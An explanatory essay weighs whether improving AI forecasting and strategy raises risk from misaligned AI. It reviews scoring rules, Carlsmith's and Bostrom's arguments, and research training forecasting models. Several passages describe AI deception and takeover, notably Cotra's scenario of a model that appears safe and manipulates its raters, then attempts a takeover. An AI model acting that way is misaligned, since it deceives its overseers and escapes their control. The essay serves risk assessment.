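# Whether improving AI forecasting and strategic reasoning raises risk from misaligned AI

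## What AI forecasting, strategic reasoning and misalignment are

AI forecasting is the use of AI systems, mostly large language models with a search tool and some surrounding software, to estimate how likely future events are. Strategic reasoning is the broader skill of choosing actions toward a goal while allowing for how other agents will respond. Several companies and research groups are trying to make AI systems better at both, partly to help governments and AI developers make decisions about AI. Governments and developers have a poor understanding of how the technology will develop, and they would presumably make better decisions if they could foresee its risks.

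The objection is that these skills would be just as useful to a hostile AI. A system with goals its developers never intended would need to predict what people will do, plan around them and judge what it could get away with. Work on forecasting and strategy might give it those skills. How serious this is depends a good deal on the skill, because "forecasting and strategy" covers several, and some would help such a system more than others.

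### Forecasts and how to score them

A forecast is a probability for a future event that people can later check, such as a 70% chance that a particular bill passes by 30 June. A single outcome can hardly prove such a forecast wrong, because the forecast also gave the bill a 30% chance of failing. Judging a forecaster therefore takes many forecasts.

The obvious check on a forecaster is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. Events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70% happen about 70% of the time. But a forecaster can easily be well calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who says 50% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help people tell which days they will need an umbrella.

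The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, penalises that kind of uselessness as well as bad calibration. It is the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over *N* questions:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. The forecaster who always answers 50% always scores 0.25. If a second forecaster in the same town gives 90% on half the days and 10% on the rest, and it rains on 90% and 10% of those days respectively, the second forecaster averages 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second identifies which days are more likely to be rainy.

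The squaring looks arbitrary, but it does real work. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q* and reports *p*. The score the forecaster should expect is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The last term does not depend on the report, and the squared gap between *p* and *q* is zero only when the two are equal, so forecasters do best by reporting exactly what they believe. For a forecaster who believes 70%, reporting 70% has an expected score of 0.21, reporting 90% raises it to 0.25, and claiming certainty raises it to 0.30. If the rule instead scored the plain distance between report and outcome, claiming certainty would have a better expected score than reporting 70%, at 0.30 compared with 0.42. A forecaster whose pay depended on that rule would learn to exaggerate.

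Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasters can't improve their expected score by reporting something other than what they believe, and strictly proper if doing so always lowers it. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) write in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that such rules encourage forecasters to assess carefully and to be honest. These rules are also useful for training AI, because once a question resolves, the forecast's score can serve as a training signal without a human having to judge the reasoning.

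All this algebra assumes that *q* doesn't change with the forecaster's report. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that John McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956. It fails when a prediction can affect the outcome, as a public prediction about the stock market can. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) showed that in such cases the report with the best expected score is generally not the honest one.

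### Four abilities in one business decision

A bakery chain is thinking of opening a shop in a town that already has one bakery. Its analyst starts with forecasting, which means predicting what will happen, such as whether the builders will finish the new housing estate by spring and whether flour will cost more next year. The chain's own choices have little effect on either.

Planning means deciding what to do, such as how large a lease to sign, what to charge, and whether to open before or after Christmas. Good forecasts inform these decisions, but an analyst could get every probability right and still recommend a foolish lease. Planning also needs a harder kind of forecast. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) distinguishes plain forecasts, conditional forecasts (if X happens, how likely is Y?) and causal forecasts (how much would X change the chance of Y?). Chains tend to open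 shops in towns that are already growing, so the correct answer to "If we open, will trade on the high street pick up?" can be yes even if the new shop does nothing for the high street. The planner needs the causal answer, which nobody can score directly because they can only observe what happens with the shop or without it, not both.

Opponent modelling means predicting what a particular agent will do, including how that agent will react to one's own moves. In the bakery example, the analyst has to predict whether the owner of the existing bakery will cut her prices. That may depend on how the chain arrives, since a small sandwich counter might provoke no response while a large shop next door might start a price war. She will also be guessing how the chain would respond to a price cut, so the analyst has to work out what she believes about the chain. This requires what psychologists call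 theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend, including what they believe about oneself. Unlike the price of flour, which does not change when someone predicts it, the baker's prices may well change if she hears of the chain's plan. Strategic reasoning is planning that takes such reactions into account.

Finally, the chain has to know its own situation. It is new to the market, its cash is limited, and its bank will look at the first year's accounts before deciding whether to renew the loan. A chain that knows about the review might push its losses into the second year. AI researchers use "situational awareness" to mean a model's knowledge of what it is, who develops it and what stage of training, testing or use it is in, together with the ability to act on that knowledge. They have a similar worry about it, because a model that can tell a test from real use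 can behave well for the test.

Situational awareness takes more than general knowledge about AI. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an example borrowed from analytic philosophy. Brad Pitt, who has amnesia, reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine for a serious condition. He does not look for the medicine because he does not know that he is Brad Pitt. Similarly, a model can learn many facts in training about how developers test language models, but those facts will not change its behaviour on a test until it applies them to itself. Situational awareness does not require consciousness. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) treats it as a matter of degree that researchers can test through behaviour, and distinguishes it from awareness as philosophers and psychologists use the word.

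A system can have some of the four abilities without the others. Weather models forecast well but don't plan, and a chess program plans against an opponent without any information about its own developers or the world beyond the board. The abilities may be harder to separate in a large language model, because its training covers nearly every subject at once.

### Misalignment, and having an ability versus using it

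A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two ways this can happen without anyone designing the system to be malicious. First, developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, systems trained on people's ratings of their answers became better at persuading the raters but no better at answering correctly. Second, a system may learn the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place in a game level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

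Misalignment can be harmless, as when an agent walks to the wrong end of a game level. It becomes dangerous when the system also has an ability that it is disposed to use against people. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes capabilities, which could let a system become uncontrollable, from propensities, which determine whether it would use them that way. Similarly, the bakery chain may have enough cash to sell below cost until its rival closes, but no inclination to do so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds opportunity as a further condition, meaning that people must deploy the system somewhere with enough access and permissions for it to do harm.

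Training a model to forecast better mainly improves its capability, and there is no obvious reason why it should make the model more inclined to deceive anyone. The worry is that it could make a system that already has a bad disposition, for whatever reason, more effective. Uuk and colleagues note that people might still control a misaligned system through sufficient safety measures, but that what counts as sufficient depends on how capable the system is. Better forecasting and strategy could therefore make safety measures that were once sufficient inadequate. Developers cannot simply check that the bad disposition is absent, because research on propensities is sparse and, as Uuk and colleagues acknowledge, capability and propensity are sometimes hard to separate.

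Existing lists of dangerous capabilities support the objection more clearly for strategic reasoning than for forecasting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists capabilities that could contribute to loss of control, which it defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. The list includes planning (under agentic capabilities), theory of mind and situational awareness. Uuk and colleagues drew eight properties from the literature on how control might fail, including agency, strategic deception and situational awareness. Neither list includes predicting world events. The report's list is explicitly incomplete, so the omission proves little, but the objector still has to show either that forecasting itself is useful to a misaligned system or that training for it also improves the listed abilities.

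### Who builds the tools, and why

Startups do much of the work of building AI forecasting systems. Alexander names FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen, and describes their products as specialised AI systems with a forecasting harness. A harness, or scaffold, is software that gives a model search, tools and a fixed procedure without changing the model itself. Larger developers, including xAI and Google DeepMind, have entered their own systems in public comparisons. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the best entries now roughly match superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records).

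*Design sketches* (2026), from the research group Forethought, describes in detail three tools that could be built for what it calls strategic awareness.

With "ambient superforecasting", a user types in a question as they would into a search engine, such as how good UK AI will be in two years. The system turns this vague question into several precise ones, looks up how often comparable things have happened, searches for other relevant information and returns probabilities with an explanation. "Scenario planning on tap" takes a situation and a proposed intervention, and identifies the main actors. It then steps forward in time, simulating each actor's decisions like a player in a role-playing game, while a "game master" component judges the consequences. After hundreds of these simulations, it reports the common outcomes and the points where a small change could substantially alter the result.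 The last tool automates open-source intelligence, which means using public information to infer what governments, companies and individuals are doing. A reader clicks on a statement in the news and gets a report on the likely incentives behind it.

Only the first of these tools is forecasting in the strict sense. A scenario tool has to model how each actor responds to the others, and its search for points of leverage is close to planning. Inferring motives from public statements is theory of mind applied to organisations. The outputs of these last two tools are also much harder to grade. Forethought concedes that nobody can check whether a scenario about 2030 was informative until 2030, whereas ordinary forecasting questions resolve and can be scored. In theory, none of the three tools requires a model to have information about itself, although the future of AI is among the subjects the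 tools' designers most want help with.

Their reason is that the world is heading toward advanced AI with, in Forethought's words, "very little understanding of the precise trajectory we're on". Better tools could help people find the important branch points, keep up if AI progress accelerates, and notice a gradual loss of human influence that would otherwise be hard to see. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) adds that even a small speed-up could matter if it means that a capability which reduces a risk arrives before the one that creates it. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), a personal essay, makes the boldest claim, that most of the risk of an AI takeover comes from "unforced errors" by powerful people who do not want a takeover but underestimate its likelihood. If people came to hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about that risk,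 the essayist's probability of takeover would more than halve. This is one person's judgment, and it assumes that companies and governments would act on what they had learned even when they faced competitors.

Forethought expects the tools to be used mainly by governments, companies and other organisations, since they may need a lot of time and computing power. It calls them "double-edged swords", though its best guess is that their overall effect is positive. It describes misuse by humans, such as people scheming at everyone else's expense and rich actors buying the strongest foresight to outmanoeuvre the rest. But Uuk and colleagues report that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith singles out three properties of AI systems that might themselves seek power over people: advanced capabilities, agentic planning and "strategic awareness".

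The 2024 essay does consider the case where the AI system is the one that benefits. Under the heading "aligned capabilities", it compares the knowledge that developers can use for their own goals with the knowledge that AI systems can use for theirs. Forethought wants the developers' share to be high, because a takeover becomes more likely if the systems' share is higher. The systems could then use powers that people do not have, and people who did not know about those powers would be caught off guard.

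## The objection and its premises

The worry that AI systems might use what they know for their own goals, which Forethought raises about AI knowledge in general, applies directly to tools for forecasting and strategy. Written out in full, the objection to building such tools has five premises:

1. A misaligned AI that acts against people needs to predict events, plan, model its overseers and know its own situation.
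2. Work on AI forecasting and strategy improves those skills.
3. The improvement is available to the AI system itself, not only to the people who use it.
4. The skills would not have arrived as soon without that work.
5. The added danger exceeds the added protection that people get from better forecasts and advice.

The conclusion is that such work raises the risk from misaligned AI on balance.

Wei Dai, who proposes making AI systems better strategists in *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (2026), grants part of the objection, warning that this could backfire if the systems are misaligned. A LessWrong forum post, *differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* (2026), argues more broadly against speeding up any AI skill for the sake of safety research. One of its main complaints is that faster AI progress leaves less time for slow projects, such as campaigning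 for a pause in AI development. This is a separate objection, because it would apply even if the skill were useless to a misaligned system.

### What follows if a premise fails

The first four premises show only that the work adds some danger. To conclude that the work raises risk on balance, the objector also has to compare that danger with the protection it provides.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that there is a 10% chance that people deploy a misaligned system with a real opportunity to act against them, and a 20% chance that it succeeds if they do. The overall risk is 0.10 × 0.20 = 2%. Suppose work on forecasting and strategy then raises the system's chance of success to 25%. If the same work also helps developers recognise dangerous systems and cuts the chance of deployment to 7%, the overall risk falls to 1.75%. If it cuts that chance only to 9%, the risk rises to 2.25%. The risk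 stays at 2% if the chance of deployment falls to 8%, which means the work prevents one in five dangerous deployments.

The first four premises could be true in both versions of the example, so it isn't enough to point out that forecasting is "dual-use", meaning it can do both good and harm. *dual useness is a ratio*, another LessWrong post, makes this point about safety research. The important comparison is between how much a technique speeds up AI and how much it improves the chance of success, which a yes-or-no label leaves out.

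The objector still needs the first four premises, because if any of them is false, there may be no added danger to weigh. For example, a misaligned system might have no use for the skills, or the work might produce a better interface without improving anyone's predictions. The skills might also stay in a separate program that the misaligned system cannot use. This last possibility gives limited reassurance, because developers might train forecasting into a model that turns out to be misaligned, or a misaligned model might query someone else's forecasting tool through ordinary customer access.

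Suppose instead that general progress in AI would produce these skills anyway. Misaligned systems would then have them just as soon without the forecasting startups, so the startups would add no danger. The objection would only be a warning that overseers should expect misaligned systems to forecast and plan well, and should design their safety measures accordingly.

If good AI forecasting is coming anyway, work to improve it adds less risk, but also much less benefit, because governments and companies will get the forecasting without it. Forethought raises this concern about its own proposals, saying that larger models and commercial investment may soon overtake many projects to improve AI forecasting. The work could still have some value, for example if early demonstrations persuade AI companies and governments to prepare sooner, but the case for it would then rest on a claim about how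 quickly people adopt AI forecasting.

The work probably brings some skills forward by a few months and others by much longer. A commenter on *differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* argues that the most worrying skills are those that would help with a takeover but that AI companies are not already trying to train, such as finding flaws in the schemes developers use to control their models. A small group of researchers could have a large effect on such a skill because nobody else is working on it.

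People who want to speed up safety-relevant skills often hold that the work is very tractable, and also that it could hardly speed up AI in general because the companies have already found the easy improvements. The post argues that these are hard to believe together if safety-relevant skills overlap with general ones. The commenter replies that they may not overlap much. For example, one of the few living speakers of Ainu could make language models far better at Ainu without making them better at debating ethics. But forecasting and strategy are less self-contained than a language, so the analogy is only weak support for the reply.

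If the protection exceeds the danger, the work still adds some danger, and the objection becomes a reason to do it carefully. Developers could keep forecasting tools separate from their most capable general models, or give overseers access first. Another version of the objection doesn't depend on which is greater. The LessWrong post's author is not confident that speeding up safety-relevant skills does net harm, but calls it a bad bet because other safety work looks equally promising and less risky. Someone could accept that forecasting tools make the world slightly safer and still think their builders should work on something else.

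### Where the first premise comes from

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes six "superpowers" that would be especially useful to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book, lists them as intelligence amplification (making itself smarter), strategizing (to achieve distant goals and overcome opposition), social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An AI has one of these superpowers only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation in that area.

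In Bostrom's scenario, an AI first becomes the main force behind its own improvement. It then prepares in secret, making a robust long-term plan while pretending to be friendly, and finally acts in the open. Strategic skill matters most during the secret phase, but the AI doesn't need to have it from the start. Bostrom thinks that an AI with a few narrow strengths could use them to acquire others. For example, one that is good at AI research could build its own social skills. If he is right, the objection is weaker, because an AI that can teach itself strategy has less need for anyone to have taught it beforehand.

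Bostrom's superpowers are abilities an AI could use to pursue whatever goals it has. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of the book, gives separate theses for whether a superintelligence could bring people under its control and for what goals it might have. The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted the link between intelligence and power. The reading-group guide quotes him pointing out that most of the growth in brain size came before humans appeared and brought no comparable gain in power. A superintelligent machine might be to a person what an elephant is to a mouse, with a much bigger brain but no control over the mouse.

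Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets a lower bar and defines it more precisely. The report gives a six-premise argument that starts with the feasibility of building a certain kind of AI and ends in existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and later at more than 10%. The AI in question has three properties:

- **Advanced capability.** It outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion, or business and military strategy.
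- **Agentic planning.** It uses models of the world to choose plans that serve its objectives, and then carries them out.
- **Strategic awareness.** The models it uses in planning represent with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real world.

Carlsmith's rough test of strategic awareness is whether a system's models would let it work out, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, fails because its models cover only the board. Writing an excellent business plan on request doesn't make a language model an agentic planner, since it may not be choosing its words to achieve any objective of its own.

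In Carlsmith's argument, a capable system with bad objectives has a reason to seek power, because power is useful for a wide variety of goals. But the system can act on that reason only if it has strategic awareness, meaning that it understands what power would do for it. This makes capability harder to separate from propensity. A system with bad objectives might behave harmlessly because it doesn't understand that controlling more computers would help it get what it wants. If developers taught it strategy, its behaviour could become much worse even if its objectives stayed the same.

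Carlsmith's test is a threshold, and a system that reads widely may pass it without special training in forecasting. The objector therefore needs to claim that further improvement past that threshold makes the system more dangerous still. Carlsmith's later essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* suggests when this would be true. It observes that the classic arguments for AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that AI systems could take over very easily, by many routes. Without that assumption, a system faces more complex trade-offs in deciding whether to try. A system that could win easily would gain little from better forecasts, and a very weak one would lose however well it forecast. Better judgment should matter most to the systems in between, which might succeed or might be shut down for trying.

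*Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, includes a story with such a calculation. A company called Magma uses human feedback to train a model called Alex on many kinds of tasks, including forecasting. Magma races to build the most powerful model it can and takes only obvious safety precautions. Cotra adopts these assumptions to see what follows, not because she thinks they are true.

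Alex becomes a creative planner with a broad understanding of the world. Cotra expects it to develop situational awareness as well, a cluster of skills that include making predictions about itself as distinct from the rest of the world, and understanding both the outside forces that shaped it and its position relative to actors who may have power over it. Cotra treats situational awareness as a spectrum. A typical video-game character has none, while a dog that waits until nobody is looking to steal food has some. Alex has more, like an English student who knows exactly how a professor's politics affect the marking.

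Because Alex has situational awareness, it understands that its rewards depend on people who make systematic mistakes, so it can score best by always appearing safe and manipulating those people when that works. Cotra calls this "playing the training game". Later, Magma runs so many copies of Alex that its staff lose track of what they are doing, and the copies attempt a takeover when they expect to succeed, which requires forecasting how people will respond. Cotra thinks that if Magma catches and penalises an early attempt, Alex will probably become more patient and calculating.

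Some later writers use a narrower definition. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) compares Carlsmith's conditions with its own, which replace strategic awareness with situational awareness. This means only that a system knows it is an AI and can tell training from real use. A system could have either kind of awareness without the other. One that had learned a lot of history might understand how people gain power but not notice that it was being tested, while another might recognise every test but have no idea what to do with power.

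### Four hard cases

The first premise, that a misaligned AI *needs* all these abilities, is a strong claim. People often argue that AI systems will need an ability for a task because humans use it, but Carlsmith's impression is that such arguments have a poor track record. For example, people might have expected driving to require a big-picture understanding of the situation, but the self-driving cars of 2021 had little of it.

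A perfect weather forecaster would be no threat by itself, because it models pressure and humidity, not people, and makes no plans. A hostile planner might find its forecasts useful, perhaps to act while a storm keeps engineers away from a data centre, but they would rarely determine whether the plan succeeded. Predictive skill is therefore not enough to make a system dangerous, and it matters a lot what the system can predict. The objection should be about predicting human affairs, especially what people will do about AI.

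Forethought raises a more troubling case, in which an AI learns to predict the stock market. The AI could develop powerful methods and hypotheses about the world while its developer saw only the prices it projected. Predicting a chipmaker's share price, for instance, might involve anticipating wars, export rules and rival firms' plans. The system might then contain much of what a strategist would want to know.

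Carlsmith's definition also requires the system to plan with this knowledge. Many prediction tasks don't seem to require such planning, at least at current levels of performance. But Carlsmith thinks a sophisticated predictor might benefit from planning what data to gather and which lines of reasoning to pursue. Training a system hard enough on prediction could produce a planner without its developers intending it or being able to tell. If traders act on its prices, such a planner would have some influence over the world, because it could skew those prices.

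A system that can also trade has a more direct route to power. In the comments on *Superintelligence 8*, one reader argues that an AI limited to buy and sell orders could still be catastrophic if it acquired a very large share of the world's assets. Another replies that people would shut down the stock markets rather than let that happen. If the reply is right, a trader that understood only prices would fail, because it would need opponent modelling to foresee how people would react to its success and to know when to stop.

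A predictor that is harmless alone could also supply the foresight for a larger system that is harmful. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive's planning with several systems. One predicts how a plan will affect long-term earnings, another generates plans that score well on that prediction, a third predicts whether human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the plan into tasks. Together they plan strategically, even though none of them has the goal of running the company.

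An AI that is very good at planning but does not know it is an AI could do great damage if people gave it authority and a bad objective. If it believed it was a human official, it might well hide its plans from its superiors. But it would not suspect that its developers can run it through many invented situations, compare the results and retrain it, so they would have a good chance of detecting a bad plan before it did harm. A misaligned system needs to know its own situation mainly to deceive its developers.

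A system that can read may not stay ignorant of its own situation. Cotra expects that "I am a machine learning model" would be as obvious to Alex as the fact that dropped objects fall. Carlsmith adds that training on large amounts of internet text seems a poor way to limit what a system understands about its strategic situation.

A system that wins through speed or numbers might have no better foresight than a person. Cotra imagines Magma deploying hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of Alex, each able to read thousands of pages in a few minutes. Researchers trying to follow them would be like someone from 1700 watching a sped-up film of everything that happened up to 2022. The copies could make up for mediocre predictions by trying many things and keeping what worked.

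But trial and error is risky against an opponent who is paying attention. Although a failed hack may go unnoticed, a failed takeover would probably lead people to shut down every copy of the AI they could find. Carlsmith similarly argues that planning is especially powerful in complex, unfamiliar environments that offer few chances for trial and error. A fast system might also use its speed to acquire foresight. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a guide to an earlier chapter of Bostrom's book, different forms of superintelligence are good at different tasks, but each could ultimately lead to the others.

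"Needs" is therefore too strong. The objector could more defensibly claim that these abilities raise a misaligned system's chance of success, especially when that chance is moderate and a failed attempt would have serious consequences. The rest of the argument works just as well with this weaker premise, but the size of the effect now matters. If a takeover would depend mainly on speed, hacking or persuasion, better forecasting would add little danger, and even a modest benefit to human overseers could outweigh it.

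## How AI forecasters are trained and how accurate they are

The objection's second premise is that work on AI forecasting and strategy improves those skills. For forecasting, developers can check this directly by comparing a system's scores with and without the work once the questions resolve. They can try to improve forecasting by training the model, which changes the model itself, or by building a scaffold around it, which doesn't.

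### Making questions from old news

Training a forecaster takes thousands of questions with known answers, and waiting for events to happen would be far too slow. Developers instead ask a language model about events that happened after its training data ends. If the data ended last year, for example, they can ask the model to predict the result of an election held last month and score the answer immediately.

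Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used this method to build OpenForecaster, which they describe in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*. They started from Qwen3-8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and about 248,000 news articles published between June 2023 and April 2025. One language model wrote up to three questions about events in each article. A second model removed questions that the article didn't clearly answer and picked the best of the rest. One question was who would be confirmed as prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025. The filtering left 52,183 of roughly 745,000 candidate questions, and the training set cost about $2,200 to make.

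Earlier projects mostly took their questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Those questions are limited in number, and most have yes-or-no answers. A model that reasons badly will still get about half of the yes-or-no questions right, and training will then reinforce the bad reasoning. A model is much less likely to be right by luck when the answer is a prime minister's name. News has its own biases, though, and about two-thirds of the answers in the training set are names of people or places.

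More than 40% of the selected questions contained the answer word for word, even though the question-writing model had instructions to avoid this. The second model rewrote these questions, and a text search found any that still contained the answer. When Chandak and colleagues trained on 30,000 questions without this cleaning, the model became worse at forecasting than before training, perhaps because it learned to look for clues to the answer in the question.

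A forecaster also needs information that is current when it makes the forecast. OpenForecaster receives up to five short extracts from a fixed news archive, all published at least a month before the question resolves. The extracts improved accuracy by 9–18% across the models Chandak and colleagues tried.

### Scoring the answers and updating the model

OpenForecaster answers each question with a guess and a probability *q* that the guess is right. Another language model checks the guess against the true answer. The score is a version of the Brier score in which higher is better:

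$$S = \begin{cases} 1-(1-q)^2 & \text{if the guess is right} \\ -q^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

Like the ordinary Brier score, it rewards honest probabilities. A guess with a chance *c* of being right scores best on average with confidence *q* = *c*, and that average is *c*². On hard questions this is tiny. A guess with a 10% chance of being right averages 0.01, barely more than the zero that any answer gets with 0% confidence. A model trained on this score alone answered "Unknown", with almost no confidence, about 40% of the time.

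Chandak and colleagues fixed this by adding one point for each correct guess. The 10% guess is then worth 0.11. The extra point doesn't depend on *q*, so the model still scores best by stating its honest probability. With this change, "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. Rewarding correct guesses without scoring the probabilities made the model so badly calibrated that its average Brier-style score fell below zero.

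The update uses reinforcement learning, which means adjusting a model so that behaviour that earned a high reward becomes more likely. Chandak and colleagues used an algorithm called GRPO, in which the model answers the same question eight times with different reasoning. The algorithm compares each reward with the group's average, then makes the reasoning behind better answers more likely and the reasoning behind worse ones less likely. The final training run took about 1,000 hours of computing on H100 chips, which is within reach of a university group.

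A single outcome can still reward the wrong forecast. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, gives the example of a die. The right probability for a six is one in six, but whenever a six comes up, a model that said 100% gets a higher reward than one that said one in six. Luck averages out over many questions, but it slows learning. Levy therefore rewarded a model with 1.5 billion parameters for matching current prices on the prediction market Polymarket, and its forecasts ended up closer to those prices than those of the much larger Claude Sonnet 3.5. However, market prices can be wrong, so matching them more closely does not necessarily make a model more accurate, and a model trained this way has no incentive to learn where they are wrong.

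Chandak and colleagues tested OpenForecaster on 302 questions from May to August 2025, drawn from news outlets not used in its training. It had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model about 15 times its size, although some larger models answered more questions correctly. GPT-OSS-120B did clearly better on 449 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, so some of OpenForecaster's advantage seems specific to the kind of question it was trained on.

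Some of the improvement did carry over to tasks other than forecasting. OpenForecaster became better calibrated on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and on two sets of exam-style questions, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. It seems to have learned something general about how likely its answers are to be right. Its forecasts also became more consistent with one another overall, but not in every respect. For example, the probabilities it gave to an event happening and to it not happening were less likely to add up to 100% than before.

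### Training a model to do its own research

OpenForecaster can't learn to look for better evidence during training, because a separate search program picks its news extracts. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a larger model, the 106-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air, to do the research as well as the forecasting.

AlphaBet trained in Forecast-Dojo, an environment that Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) built from 1,568 resolved Polymarket events and 18.8 million dated news articles. In this environment, a model forecasts each event on several successive dates before the event resolved. On each date, it can search the articles available by then, read them in full and run calculations before giving a probability to each possible outcome. AlphaBet trained on 3,965 event-date pairs from 1,028 of the events. Its reward was the Brier score with the sign reversed, plus a penalty for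 badly formatted answers.

The test covered 230 later events, from March to May 2026. Many had more than two possible outcomes, so the Brier score here adds up the squared errors across all of an event's possible outcomes and can be as high as 2.

| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) | Most likely outcome correct |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.771 | 22.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.731 | 41.6% |
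| GLM-4.5-Air with OpenForecaster's training method | 0.765 | 42.8% |
| GLM-4.5-Air with a scaffold (BLF) | 0.671 | 45.8% |
| AlphaBet | 0.626 | 50.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning effort | 0.624 | 50.0% |
| Polymarket prices | 0.498 | 64.5% |

After training, GLM-4.5-Air forecast as well as a much stronger general model. Training also lowered its Brier score on FutureX, a separate question set, from 0.612 to 0.528, which is an improvement. OpenForecaster's method did badly on the Forecast-Dojo events, probably because it trains a model on articles the model did not choose itself. A model trained this way used its research tools about 8 times per forecast, compared with 12 for the untrained model.

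To find out what AlphaBet had learned, Ye and colleagues saved the articles that AlphaBet and the untrained model had found, and gave them to several models that couldn't search. All of these models forecast slightly better with AlphaBet's articles, improving their Brier scores by 0.011 to 0.016. When AlphaBet and the untrained model read the same articles, AlphaBet's score was better by about 0.06. Most of AlphaBet's improvement therefore came from judging evidence better, and only a little from finding better evidence.

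Training on several dates per event also helped, especially with early forecasts. AlphaBet beat a version trained on one date per event by 0.072 on forecasts made more than two weeks before the event closed, but by only 0.017 on those made in the last three days.

AlphaBet and OpenForecaster both skip the step in standard GRPO that divides the rewards in each group of answers by their spread. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening and the model's answers cluster around 90%. If the event happens, all the answers score well and their rewards differ only slightly. If it doesn't, the differences are about nine times as large. Dividing by the spread makes the two cases count equally, so the model learns too much from the times when the event happens. Under the formula that Ye and colleagues derive, training would push this model toward about 99%. In their experiments, including this step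 made the models overconfident but hardly changed how often their top choice was right.

Ye and colleagues tested 12 models in Forecast-Dojo, and none matched the market. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.546 against the market's 0.498 (lower is better). The comparison is a little unfair to the models because traders may have had information that wasn't in the news archive. Access to research tools improved all 12 models, in some cases by more than training improved GLM-4.5-Air. GPT-5.5's score, for instance, fell from 0.698 without tools to 0.564 with them.

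### How answers leak into backtests

These results all come from backtests, in which researchers test a forecaster on events that have already happened while trying to hide the outcomes. If any outcomes leak to the forecaster, it will seem more accurate than it is.

Searching the live web can leak information about later events, even with a date limit. Publishers update old articles, and a search engine may rank a page highly because of what happened later. Chandak and colleagues therefore used monthly snapshots of news sites, which don't change. Forecast-Dojo relies on each article's recorded date, so one wrong date could let in an article published after the limit.

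The model may also have learned the answer in training. Qwen3's developers never published the date its training data ends, so Chandak and colleagues tested OpenForecaster only on events after Qwen3's release. Telling a model to ignore what it has learned doesn't solve the problem. Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of the field, cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier scores between models told to ignore outcomes they had learned and models that had never learned them.

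Small leaks matter because the claimed advantages of AI systems over human forecasters are often small. According to Metaculus, one system scored 0.0934 on 177 old questions, compared with 0.0952 for the human crowd (lower is better), but its advantage disappeared on a different set of questions. Wrongly dated search results may have helped it. Another system, AIA Forecaster, scored 0.108, compared with 0.111 for superforecasters, and its developers found leaks in 1.65% of its search results.

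Leakage is less of a problem for the claim that training works, because AlphaBet and the untrained GLM-4.5-Air searched the same archive and a leak would have helped both. Training might, however, have made AlphaBet better at exploiting a leak. Comparing AI systems with people requires live questions, whose answers nobody knows yet.

### What a scaffold adds

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the scaffold built by the startup Cassi breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters it. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning before the system gives a final probability.

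Metaculus estimates that a good scaffold improves a bot's forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. In its autumn 2025 tournament, the top five bots with scaffolds beat a simple bot without one by 5 to 11 points per question, on a scale that compares each forecaster with the others. New models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so that lead equals roughly 6 to 12 months of progress, with nine in the middle. This probably overstates what a typical scaffold adds, because the top five bots in a tournament are likely to have benefited from luck as well as skill.

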